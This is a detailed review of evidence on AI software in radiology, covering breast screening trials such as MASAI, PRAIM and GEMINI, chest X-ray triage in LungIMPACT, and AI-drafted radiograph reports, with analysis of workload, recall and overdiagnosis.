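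One trust found that its imaging system could not restrict access to individual users, so untrained staff might see the software's output. It decided to log who had completed the training, but recognised that a log would be much harder to manage in an emergency department, where more people use the system and staff change more often. Some senior clinicians asked who would be accountable if the software contributed to a missed diagnosis. Ramsay and colleagues say the training did not address this question.

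Some trusts let only super users work with the program at first. A hospital can also begin with one group of patients. The Royal Surrey County Hospital started with patients referred by general practitioners in September 2024 and added its emergency department in March 2025 (Phillips, *How AI is revolutionising chest X-ray at the Royal Surrey*).

The results of live use varied between trusts. In the second phase of the evaluation, the software prioritised about 90% of the images that were highly suspicious for cancer, where the researchers could measure this. Some trusts followed up more patients than before and others fewer, and the researchers could not tell why. Outcomes were better where CT scanning had no serious capacity problems, which makes sense because a fast X-ray report does little for a patient who then waits weeks for a CT scan. The economic analysis found lower overall costs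 and a negligible gain in patients' health, but it lacked some data on the cost of introducing the software. Many trusts were poorly equipped to monitor the software's impact.

### Reordering the queue

A hospital can use a program's output at several points in the workflow. The simplest use is to change the order in which radiologists read cases. In one NHS network, the radiologist sees "critical", "high" or "standard" beside each case on the worklist and reads the critical ones first.

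Moving X-rays that the software flags to the front of the queue can shorten a dangerous wait, but it cannot correct a misreading, and it makes other patients wait longer. Suppose 100 X-rays are waiting and each takes two minutes to read. In random order, a radiologist finishes the average X-ray after about 100 minutes. If the software moves 20 to the front, the radiologist finishes those after about 20 minutes on average and the other 80 after about 120. The 20 patients wait about 80 minutes less on average, while the other 80, including any whose cancer the software overlooked, wait about 20 minutes longer. The total wait is the same, and the radiologist saves no time.

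Whether it is worth using AI to reorder the reading queue depends on how long the queue is and what happens after the report. In the LungIMPACT trial, reordering chest X-rays had no significant effect on the lung cancer pathway. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) advises against it for X-rays requested by general practitioners.

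### Marks during the reading

Some software shows its marks, heatmap or score while the clinician is still interpreting the image. This is meant to catch oversights, such as a small nodule behind a rib that a radiologist would have recognised but never looked at. However, the clinician may see the advice before forming an opinion, and then follow a wrong mark (a commission error) or pass over a lesion because the software left it unmarked (an omission error).

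Every reader still has to read the images, so the software can save time only by speeding up the search, and false marks can cancel that saving. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, pooled two studies of this approach in mammography. Readers found 31% more cancers with the marks, but the uncertainty range was from 10% fewer to 91% more.

### The software as an independent second reader

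In breast screening, software can replace the second human reader. The first reader works without seeing the software's output, and an arbitrator settles any disagreement between them. The software can catch a cancer that the first reader missed, but only if the arbitrator agrees it is there. The service misses any cancer that the human second reader would have found but the software does not.

Using the software as the second reader saves a great deal of time, but extra arbitration may offset some of that saving. If the software flags many more women than the human second reader did, there are more disagreements to settle. Recalling every woman whom either reader flags would avoid arbitration but increase recalls. In a German simulation that Sossavi and colleagues include, this rule could have raised the recall rate from 13.4% to as much as 25.5%, at a centre that already recalled unusually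 many women.

### Triage to one reader or two

A screening service can also use the score to decide how many people read each mammogram. In MASAI, a Swedish trial, the software scored examinations from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each examination that scored 10, and one read each of the others. The radiologists saw the software's marks only on examinations that scored 8 or more.

This saves second readings of mammograms that are very likely to be normal. The danger is that a cancer with a low score loses its second reader, and the remaining reader may look less carefully if the workflow reveals the score. Across the triage studies that Sossavi and colleagues pooled, cancer detection was about the same as with double reading, recalls were 11% lower, and the number of initial readings fell by 44% to 70%. Those studies include versions with autonomous reporting, in which no clinician reads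 the lowest-scoring mammograms.

### A safety net after the reader's decision

A safety net like the one in Vara's system prompts the reader to look again when they have called a case normal but the software has flagged it as suspicious. This can catch a cancer the reader missed, but it can also add a false alarm if the reader accepts a wrong alert. It can't prevent false alarms that the reader raises unaided, because alerts appear only after the reader calls a case normal. It also doesn't save time, since every alert means a second look.

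Hospitals can also use AI-assisted double reading outside breast screening. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, Topff and Steltenpool evaluated it at two centres as a way to find clinically relevant abnormalities that the first reading had missed.

The NHS trusts in the AI Diagnostic Fund also showed the software's reading only after the radiologist had finished, but they showed it whether or not the software had found anything suspicious. Many of them used the software to reorder the queue too. A radiologist who opens a case labelled "critical" already has some idea of what the software found, so the first reading is not fully independent.

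### An alert to the treating team

The software can also send its result straight to the clinicians treating the patient before a specialist has read the examination, as when an ECG machine prints a diagnosis. An alert can help an inexperienced clinician correct a misreading or save the patient a dangerous wait, but a false alarm may summon a specialist team unnecessarily or lead to treatment the patient doesn't need. The absence of an alert can be just as harmful if the team takes it as reassurance.

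A "normal" result can speed up care too. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* describes a pilot that began in January 2025 at a public clinic in Singapore. The treating doctor saw a heatmap and a table of findings beside the X-ray. If the software classified the X-ray as normal, the doctor could act on it immediately, and a radiologist's report followed by the next day. If the software classified it as abnormal, a radiologist reported it the same day. Doctors could override either route. This saves time for the patient and the treating doctor, but a radiologist still reports every X-ray. The added risk is that a doctor sends home a patient whose X-ray was wrongly classified as normal and has to call them back a day later.

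### Why the same program gives different results

Two of the screening simulations that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed used the same version of the program Transpara. The Swedish simulation covered two placements in the workflow, and the Danish one two thresholds. The figures in brackets are for ordinary double reading of the same examinations.

| Site | How the program was used | Cancers found per 1,000 | Women recalled |
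|---|---|---:|---:|
| Malmö, Sweden | Clears the lowest scores; two people read the rest | 8.19 (8.60) | 2.81% (3.60%) |
| Malmö, Sweden | Replaces the second reader | 8.12 (8.60) | 3.80% (3.60%) |
| Southern Denmark | Replaces the second reader, lower threshold | 5.53 (5.74) | 3.36% (2.70%) |
| Southern Denmark | Replaces the second reader, higher threshold | 5.13 (5.74) | 2.71% (2.70%) |

In Malmö, using the program to clear the examinations with the lowest scores reduced recalls, while using it to replace the second reader slightly increased them. Both uses found almost the same number of cancers. No human can raise a false alarm about an examination the software has cleared. As a second reader, the software can only add to the examinations flagged by the first reader, and arbitrators must then decide which women to recall. In Denmark, lowering the threshold found 0.4 more cancers and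 led to 6.5 more recalls per 1,000 women. Both studies simulated these workflows using past screening decisions, so they can't show how arbitrators would have responded to the software's findings. GEMINI, a Scottish study that compared 17 workflows for another program, also found that the benefits depended on the workflow.

The software's effect depends partly on the hospital. Replacing a second reader with software means missing more cancers where that reader was very good. Reordering the reading queue helps more where the queue is long, provided that the hospital can offer a prompt CT scan afterwards. Hospitals also differ in what they use the software to flag. Annalise's software classified 80% of X-rays as abnormal in Storey and colleagues' trial, but the Manchester configuration would have prioritised only 22%. The patients and software versions differed, but so did the purpose, since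 one hospital group wanted to identify normal X-rays and the other wanted to find those that might show cancer.

A pilot's result therefore applies to a specific program, threshold, placement and site, and a hospital that changes any of them needs to test again. The consequences of the 31 significant misses in the silent trial would have depended heavily on where the software was placed in the workflow. If the software only reorders the queue, a radiologist still reads those X-rays, but later. If the treating doctor acts on the "normal" label, some of the patients may go home before the radiologist finds the problem. With autonomous reporting, no radiologist would read those X-rays.

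## Results from breast screening

According to the October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the evidence that AI helps clinicians find disease is strongest for breast screening and colonoscopy, because researchers have tested both in randomised trials. The main breast screening results come from Sweden, Germany and the UK. In most of these studies, readers using the software found more cancers than readers without it and recalled about as many women. It is much less clear how many of the extra cancers would have harmed anyone, and several of the published workload savings come from simulations.

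### The Swedish randomised trial

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) took place within Sweden's public screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the program Transpara gave each examination a risk score, and only those with the top score had two readers. Radiologists also saw the program's marks on high-scoring examinations.

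In an early analysis of 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They recalled 2.2% of women with AI and 2.0% without, and 1.5% of each group had a false alarm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper from July 2026, gives later detection figures of 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, an increase of 29% with an uncertainty range of 9% to 51%.

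Radiologists could achieve a higher detection rate by finding tumours that would never have caused trouble, so a higher rate doesn't prove that screening has improved. The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening failed to catch. In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Lund University, the trial's home institution, presents this as 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 against 93, in *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

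The trial did not establish that reduction. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at worst only slightly worse than the old one. This design makes sense when the new method has another advantage, in this case less reading. The researchers choose in advance the largest worsening they would accept, called the margin. MASAI's was 20%, so the AI group's interval cancer rate could be up to 1.2 times the control group's. The researchers then calculate a 95% confidence interval, the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well. The new method passes if the whole range is below 1.2.

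In MASAI the range was 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported reading narrowly passed. The data fit anything from a true reduction of 35% to a true increase of 18%. To establish a reduction, the whole range would have to lie below 1. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. AI-supported reading probably didn't let many more cancers through, and it may well have let through fewer.

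The AI group had fewer interval cancers of the more serious types than the control group, with 75 against 89 that were invasive, 38 against 48 that were larger than two centimetres or more advanced, and 43 against 59 of the more aggressive subtypes. The same caution applies to these differences, because one tumour can appear in all three counts and Gommers and colleagues present the counts only as description.

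The clearest gain was in sensitivity, which was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, while specificity was 98.5% in both. Sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus the interval cancers. The published rates imply about 338 cancers found at screening in the AI group and 262 in the control group:

AI group: 338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5%

Control group: 262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 73.8%

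If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the comparison group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. So about two-thirds of the improvement in sensitivity comes from finding more cancers at screening, and a third from having fewer interval cancers. If some of the extra cancers found at screening were harmless, part of the gain in sensitivity did not benefit the women.

MASAI changed the number of readers and also showed them Transpara's marks, so the trial can't show which change led to more cancers being found. Its results also come from version 1.7 of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, on past mammograms, version 1.7 gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rules, the newer version would send more of those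 cancers to two readers. It might do no better with interval cancers, since both versions gave the top score to about 45% of them.

### Everyday use in Germany

PRAIM, the German study of Vara's system, was much larger than MASAI but not randomised. Radiologists at 12 sites chose for each examination whether to use Vara's viewer or their ordinary one. An examination counted towards the AI group if at least one of its two readers used Vara's viewer. For 59% of the 260,739 women in that group, only one reader used it.

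This freedom to choose introduced a bias that could have invalidated the comparison. Vara's worklist showed the "normal" tags before anyone opened an image, and some radiologists read the tagged examinations in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because, for part of the study, Vara's viewer could not enlarge all four images together, and marks made in one viewer did not display properly in another when colleagues met to discuss a case. This put more healthy women in the AI group and left more of the cancers in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues calculate that even a modest amount of this switching could shift the measured detection rate by 13.6% if the software made no difference.

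The researchers learned of the habit from radiologists during the study and replaced their original analysis. The new analysis estimates how likely each examination was to be read in Vara's viewer, given its readers and whether the software had tagged it "normal". It gives most weight to examinations that could easily have been read either in the viewer or outside it. This correction greatly affects the results.

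| PRAIM result | With AI, uncorrected | Without AI, uncorrected | With AI, corrected | Without AI, corrected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

Before the correction, the AI group had clearly more recalls, and a smaller share of the recalled women had cancer. Afterwards, both comparisons favoured AI. One likely reason for the change is that the radiologists who used Vara's viewer most also tended to recall more women. The correction is sensible, and the researchers tested it by applying the same method to a sham intervention that should have had no effect. The difference they found was small, as they had hoped, at 0.8%, but the uncertainty range was about 10% either way. The test could therefore have missed a remaining bias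 of several per cent. Such a bias would probably not eliminate the 17.6% increase in detection (uncertainty range 5.7% to 30.8%), but it could easily change the small difference in recalls.

Vara paid for PRAIM and helped design the study, analyse the data and write the paper. Three of the researchers were Vara employees with stock options. The researchers have published the data and the analysis code, so others can check the correction.

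Non-randomised studies found a larger increase in cancer detection with AI than the trials did. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled five such studies, including PRAIM, and found a 22% increase, with a range of 8% to 37%. In three trials that were randomised or had each mammogram read both ways, the increase was 13%, with a range from 17% fewer cancers detected to 55% more. The reviewers note that confounding, meaning differences between the groups other than the software, would produce this pattern. But the trials' range is also wide because there were only three of them, and MASAI's estimate was higher than PRAIM's. Both studies found an increase, and because MASAI was randomised, it is hard to attribute the whole increase to selective use of the software.

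### How readers handled the flags

In PRAIM, radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts, which the software raised when it disagreed with them. They accepted 1,077 of these alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Of the women recalled after an alert, 38% had cancer, more than twice the usual share.

Eisemann and colleagues say that radiologists would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. That may be slightly overstated, because in Germany one reader's suspicion is enough to send a case to a consensus meeting, and the other reader might have flagged some of them. The 204 cancers among 260,739 women amount to about 0.8 per 1,000, close to the corrected difference of one per 1,000 between the groups, so the safety net could account for most of the gain.

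Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts. Nobody yet knows how many of those women had cancer, but the researchers plan to find out from two to three years of follow-up.

In Scotland, NHS Grampian tried a similar check after both human readers had finished. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes this study, called GEMINI, which used a program called Mia. All the women had ordinary double reading with arbitration. If the result was normal but Mia flagged the case for recall, two or three senior readers looked at the mammogram again with Mia's marks on it.

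The study covered 10,889 of the 17,421 women who came for screening between February and October 2023. A computer fault kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching Mia, though cancer and recall rates in that group were close to everyone else's. Mia could not read another 1,260 examinations.

Ordinary reading found 106 cancers. Mia flagged another 1,345 examinations, and the senior readers recalled 55 of the women and found 11 more cancers. An arbitrator had already considered four of these 11 cases and decided against recall. Cancer was found in 20% of the extra recalls, close to the 21.9% of recalls in the centre's routine screening.

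The Scottish readers reviewed 122 flagged examinations for each cancer they found, and the German radiologists reviewed 11. The software and the women screened differed between the studies, but two design differences probably explain most of this gap. Mia flagged 12.4% of examinations for the extra review, while Vara's safety net was set to trigger on about 1.5%. The Scottish flags also came after two readers and any arbitrator had already found the cancers that were easier to see.

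Reviews of the Scottish flags were fairly quick, with 63% taking 30 seconds or less. In just over half of the dismissed cases, reviewers dismissed the flag because they saw no notable change from the woman's earlier mammograms, which Mia does not use.

### Arbitration in the NHS studies of Google's system

Two NHS studies of Google's mammography system, published in March 2026, show that screening results depend heavily on the arbitrators when software replaces the second reader.

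A study by Kelly and colleagues covered 115,973 women at five screening services. The software flagged 25% of the women who went on to have an interval cancer. In 58% of those cases it marked the exact place, so lucky guessing is an unlikely explanation. The researchers then simulated replacing the second reader with the software, and counted every cancer that either the first reader or the software flagged. Detection would have risen by 17.7% at services that arbitrate all recalls, and by slightly more at services that arbitrate only disagreements. These figures don't account for arbitration, so they include cancers flagged by the software that an arbitrator might have dismissed.

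In the second study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London services. They paired the original first reader's decision with either the original second reader's or the software's. Twenty-two NHS readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated the 8,732 cases that needed it. These readers could see the software's marks, and their decisions did not affect the women's care.

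After arbitration, the human-and-software pair did about as well as the two humans, and most of the gain predicted in the simulation disappeared. The pair's sensitivity was 49.2%, against 48.0% for the two humans, and its specificity was 96.8%, against 96.5%. The sensitivities are low because the researchers, like Kelly and colleagues, counted every cancer found within 39 months. The pair detected 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women and the two humans 7.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

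| When the cancer came to light | Cancers | Two humans: flagged, then recalled | Human and software: flagged, then recalled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At the original screening | 352 | 100%, then 92.6% | 99.1%, then 92.3% |
| Between screenings | 136 | 15.4%, then 5.9% | 32.4%, then 8.8% |
| At the next screening | 235 | 12.8%, then 5.5% | 34.0%, then 8.1% |

The software doubled the share of future interval cancers that were flagged, but arbitrators dismissed most of these flags. In 93 cases, they overruled the software when the woman had cancer or was later diagnosed with it. Of these cancers, 13 were found at the original screening, 28 between screenings and 52 at the next screening.

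*Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026), written by two Google employees, describes these as cases in which arbitrators mistakenly overruled correct decisions by the AI, and calls for research on trust and on explaining the software's output. That description is reasonable for about half the cases. Of the 84 cancers whose position the researchers knew, the software had marked 24 accurately with no other marks, and another 20 accurately but with marks elsewhere too. In four women with more than one cancer, it had found one and missed another. In the remaining 36 cases, it had marked the wrong place. An arbitrator who looks at the marked spot, finds healthy tissue and dismisses the flag has judged that spot correctly, and a better explanation of the mark would not have helped.

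The arbitrators also prevented many unnecessary recalls by overruling the software on 2,307 of the 3,124 women without cancer whom it had flagged for recall. If they had accepted every flag they overruled, they would have recalled 2,400 more women, of whom 93 (about 4%) had a cancer that was found during follow-up. Ordinarily, 18% of women recalled by these services had one. No screening service would accept so many extra recalls for so few cancers, so the practical problem is to distinguish the 93 women with cancer from the 2,307 without it.

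Earlier mammograms may be part of the problem. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier images available, compared with half of all cases that went to arbitration with the software. Google's system, like Mia, doesn't use them. An unchanged spot is usually harmless, which is why comparing images removes so many false alarms, but a slow-growing cancer can also look unchanged. Warren and colleagues suggest including earlier images in the software's predictions, reducing stray marks and showing arbitrators the software's confidence in each mark.

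The result also agrees with older research. In the studies that Sossavi and colleagues pooled, replacing one human reader with software left detection essentially unchanged (ratio 0.98). The main argument for using software as a second reader is that it saves time.

### Measured and simulated workload

Radiologists in MASAI did 44% fewer readings, a reduction counted in a working screening programme. The closest comparison from routine care is a Danish region that uses AI in its screening, where reading workload fell by 33.5% and recalls by 20.5%, according to research that de Vries and colleagues cite. Most other figures involve some modelling.

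| Study | Change in workload | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | 44% fewer readings | Counted in a live trial |
| GEMINI, extra review only | 6% more readings | Counted in live use |
| GEMINI, main workflow | 19% to 31% fewer readings | Partly simulated |
| Google, five services | 32% less reading time | Simulated |
| Google, two services | 36% and 44% less reading time | Real arbitration decisions, assumed reading times |

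The live part of GEMINI added work. The reduction in workload comes from a simulation in which the second reader skips every examination that the first reader and Mia both classify as normal. The best-known figure, a 31% reduction, is also based on one person reviewing each extra flag. The reduction falls to 25% with two reviewers and 19% with three, and the live study used two or three.

The Google estimates depend on how long arbitration takes. The researchers assumed that it takes as much time as five ordinary readings:

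total reading time = ordinary readings + 5 × arbitrations

At the five services, using the software as second reader would have removed 115,973 ordinary readings, one for each woman whose images it could process. It would also have added 4,668 arbitrations, equivalent to 23,340 readings, which would have offset a fifth of the saving. In the arbitration study, which covered two services, arbitrations rose by 22% at the one that already arbitrated every recall and by 142% at the one that arbitrated only disagreements.

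PRAIM measured reading time directly, but only in Vara's viewer. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged "normal", 30 seconds on those without a message and 99 seconds on those with a safety-net alert. Examinations that the software finds clearly normal are probably quicker to read even without the tag. The researchers had no reading times from the control group, so the figures can't show whether radiologists spent less time overall.

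Halving screen reading may free up only a small part of a radiologist's week. In Norway, breast radiologists also examine women with symptoms, assess recalled women and perform biopsies. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) collected staffing figures from all 16 of the country's breast centres for *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. Reading screening mammograms took up 6.5 of 70.7 full-time posts, or 9% of the work, so replacing one of the two readers would save about 4.5%.

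A higher recall rate could easily cancel this saving, because each recall takes a radiologist about an hour, whereas a reading takes less than a minute on average. Hovda and colleagues estimate that an increase in recalls from 3.2% to 5.5% would add more work than the software removes. An increase of 0.2 percentage points, as in MASAI's early analysis, would require only about 0.4 of a post, against a saving of 3.3 posts. If the service keeps recalls under control, it still saves a modest amount of work. Hovda and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of AI may be better detection.

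### Extra cancers and overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death. The woman gains nothing from the diagnosis but may go through surgery, radiotherapy and years of worry. Doctors can't tell which tumours are overdiagnosed, so researchers estimate the number by comparing groups of women over time.

Much of the concern is about ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells are still confined to a milk duct. Some of these lesions would never become invasive, even if left untreated. In PRAIM, radiologists found 1.4 in-situ cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 0.8 per 1,000 screened without it. For invasive cancers the rates were 5.2 and 4.8, a difference that could be due to chance. In-situ disease therefore made up about 60% of the extra detection. Of the 204 cancers found after safety-net alerts, 61 (30%) were in situ, compared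 with 17% of all cancers in the control group.

Among the invasive cancers in PRAIM, radiologists with AI found more low-grade tumours, which tend to grow slowly, than radiologists without it (1.2 against 0.9 per 1,000), and fewer high-grade ones (0.6 against 0.8). Using AI does not change which tumours the women have. Either the lower rate of high-grade tumours is due to chance, which is quite possible with so many subgroups, or the correction left some difference between the groups, or radiologists with AI missed some aggressive cancers. Follow-up should help distinguish between these explanations.

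GEMINI's numbers are too small for firm conclusions. Four of its 11 extra cancers were in situ, a higher share than in ordinary reading, but three of those four were high grade and so more likely to become invasive.

MASAI's results look more reassuring. Most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. Useful early detection would produce this pattern, but so would finding small invasive tumours that would have stayed harmless for the rest of a woman's life. Gommers and colleagues also found that sensitivity rose for invasive cancer but not for in-situ cancer. This is weak evidence about how many in-situ cancers the radiologists found, because in-situ disease rarely surfaces between screenings, so its measured sensitivity is high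 with or without AI and has little room to rise.

Randomisation should have given the two groups nearly the same number of cancers to begin with. Yet by the end of follow-up, the AI group had about 420 diagnoses, at screening or afterwards, and the control group had about 355. Radiologists found some 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group, but only 11 fewer surfaced later as interval cancers. The remaining difference of 65 must be some mixture of cancers that would have surfaced after follow-up ended, cancers that never would have, and chance. If most would have surfaced eventually, the AI group should have fewer cancers than the control group at the next screening, provided both groups are screened the same way.

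The long follow-up in the Google studies is encouraging because it showed that the software had flagged a quarter of interval cancers in advance. These cancers are usually found through symptoms, so detecting them at screening is not overdiagnosis, and at least some of what the software can find would matter to patients. In the arbitration study, though, readers recalled few of the women whose cancers it had flagged.

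A larger trial now under way in England, the £10 million EDITH trial, is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). It began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026 and will extend to 30 sites, with at least one radiologist still reading every mammogram (Zhang, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, Xinhua, 2026). The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists (*'Real potential but not a quick fix'*). Because England screens women every three years, a full count of interval cancers is unlikely before about 2032.

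## Results from chest X-rays and other hospital imaging

Outside breast screening, researchers have mostly asked whether reading software saves time, which can mean several things. *Reading time* is how long a reader spends on one examination. *Reporting delay* is how long a patient's image waits for a finished report, mostly in a queue. *Total workload* is all the staff time an examination leads to, including dismissing false flags and doing extra scans. *Patient outcome* covers when the patient is diagnosed, when treatment starts and how the disease turns out. If an X-ray waits two days in a queue and takes a radiologist three minutes to read, halving the reading time means the report is ready only 90 seconds sooner.

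### LungIMPACT

The LungIMPACT trial measured reporting delay and patient outcomes. Between July 2023 and December 2024, five NHS trusts in England ran a program called qXR on chest X-rays requested by general practitioners. The trial randomised days rather than patients. Notifications of X-rays that qXR found abnormal were sent to the radiology worklist only on some weekdays, so that staff could report those X-rays at once. The analysis covered 93,326 X-rays, and 558 people turned out to have lung cancer.

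| Median time from chest X-ray | Reordering on | Reordering off |
|---|---:|---:|
| To the report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| To an urgent cancer referral | 14 days | 15 days |
| To a CT scan, for any reason | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| To the start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the time to the report differed significantly between the two groups, and the stage of the cancers at diagnosis was similar. The wait for a CT scan looks longer than the wait for a diagnosis because Woznitza and colleagues counted every later scan, including those for unrelated problems. They checked records by hand and found that the X-ray had never prompted a scan more than 14 days later.

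The ratio of time to diagnosis between the groups was 0.98, with an uncertainty range of 0.83 to 1.16. This result makes a large reduction unlikely but does not rule out a reduction of several days. The researchers designed the trial to detect a reduction of ten days.

In the published counts, 1,452 of 42,833 patients (3.4%) had a CT scan within 14 days with reordering on, compared with 1,314 of 44,112 (3.0%) with it off. The table does not show this difference, and comparing scan speed only among people scanned within 14 days cannot detect it. The difference was not a planned outcome and may be due to chance, although a gap of that size would be unusual by chance if the researchers had randomised patients individually. It may also be related to the interim results behind AuntMinnie's headline *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing*, which is more hopeful than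 the final results support. Even if reordering did get four more people per 1,000 scanned within two weeks, cancer diagnoses came no sooner.

Staff could see qXR's marks on every day of the LungIMPACT trial, so the trial tested only the reordering of the queue. It can't show whether a hospital does better with the software than without it.

### Where the 13 hours went

The 13 hours saved were about 1% of the 46 days that patients with cancer waited for a diagnosis, so even a hospital that passed the whole saving on to patients would have given them their diagnosis only half a day sooner. Reordering also helped the slowest reports least. A quarter of X-rays still waited more than 93 hours with reordering on, compared with 99 hours with it off.

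The half day was then lost because the later steps depend on appointments. If a radiologist finishes a report on Tuesday evening instead of Wednesday morning, the patient may well get the same CT slot. "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next," Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, said in UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*. Someone has to tell the patient, book the scan, find a clinic appointment and add the case to the agenda of a specialists' meeting. England's lung cancer pathway calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray. Across the trial, hospitals carried out only 477 scans that quickly, 241 with reordering on and 236 with it off.

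An earlier trial suggests that faster reporting can help if the hospital acts on it. In *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022), radiographers reported each X-ray immediately and could send patients straight to a same-day CT scan. Unlike a notification on a worklist, this changed what happened before the patient left the hospital. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32, but the trial included only 49 cancers, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

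Two evaluations that Woznitza and colleagues cite are consistent with the same explanation but do not prove it. At one NHS trust, the time from X-ray to CT fell from 6 days to 3.6 after the trust introduced AI, but the trust had extensively redesigned its pathway at the same time. In a Scottish service, the average time to treatment fell from 58 days to 51, at an extra cost of £3.59 per X-ray, but the service had also added a radiologist, administrative support and someone to guide patients through the steps. It is therefore not known how much of either improvement came from the software.

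### When the software and the radiologist disagreed

In LungIMPACT, qXR and the final report disagreed about at least one finding on 28,261 X-rays, or 30% of the total. Experienced radiologists and reporting radiographers reviewed 26,505 of these and found something that needed action on 4,994 (19%). The paper's summary gives a higher figure, 6,750, which appears to include the 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed. Most of the actions were for the general practitioner to follow up. The reviewers suspected lung cancer in 672 cases, but the radiologist had not necessarily missed it in all of them, because the disagreement could be about something else on the same image.

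Many of the software's flags were false. On X-rays where the software and the report disagreed, qXR flagged 7,089 possible nodules, and the reviewers agreed with 1,306 of them (18%). Its accuracy across all X-rays would be higher, because these figures exclude X-rays on which the software and the report agreed completely. Staff said they could dismiss most false flags quickly.

The 558 patients with cancer give a clearer idea of what each reader missed.

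| Radiologist or radiographer's report | qXR | Cancers | Median days to diagnosis |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 |
| Abnormal | Normal | 22 | 50 |
| Normal | Abnormal | 53 | 106 |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 |

The 53 cancers that only qXR flagged are the most interesting, because the person writing the report could see the software's marks and still called the X-ray normal. Some of the flags may have had nothing to do with the tumour, since "abnormal" here meant any of 29 findings, including an enlarged heart. A reader who trusted the software more might therefore not have caught all 53. Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few cases in which a second look showed a definite mistake in the report. They plan to study the group in detail, which seems right given that these patients waited more than three months.

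Other evidence suggests that routine X-rays show cancers nobody has acted on. *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, 2026) describes a multinational study in which AI-assisted analysis of nearly 500,000 routine chest X-rays led to 209 new diagnoses of lung malignancy, or roughly one per 2,400 X-rays. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many healthy people need a CT scan for each cancer found.

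### Drafted reports

Software that drafts reports is meant to cut reading time by letting the radiologist edit a draft instead of dictating a report. The largest published test in live care comes from Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 hospitals around Chicago. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) compared 11,980 X-ray reports that radiologists wrote from an AI draft with 11,980 that the same radiologists had written before they started using drafts. The model produced each draft within seconds from the X-ray, one earlier image, the reason for the examination and the radiologist's name.

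The average time per report fell from 189 seconds to 160, a saving of 29 seconds with an uncertainty range of about 8 to 51. Over 11,980 reports, that is roughly 98 hours, or 12 eight-hour shifts. Radiologists who did not use the drafts showed no change over the same period, so a general speed-up in the department probably does not explain the saving. However, the X-rays were not randomised, so the saving would look larger than it was if radiologists used the drafts more often for straightforward cases.

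Radiologists edited the drafts a good deal, typically making about 31 word changes per 100 words of draft on chest X-rays and 63 on other X-rays. Oddly, there was no sign that heavier editing reduced the saving.

Huang and colleagues checked accuracy in two ways. Radiologists reviewed 800 reports without knowing which half had been written with a draft, and they rated the two kinds about equally. However, all the reviewers of a report gave it the same accuracy rating only 61% of the time, and that much disagreement could hide a small drop in quality. The researchers also counted the corrections that radiologists later added to finished reports, which capture only the errors that somebody notices. There were 16 before the drafts and 17 with them.

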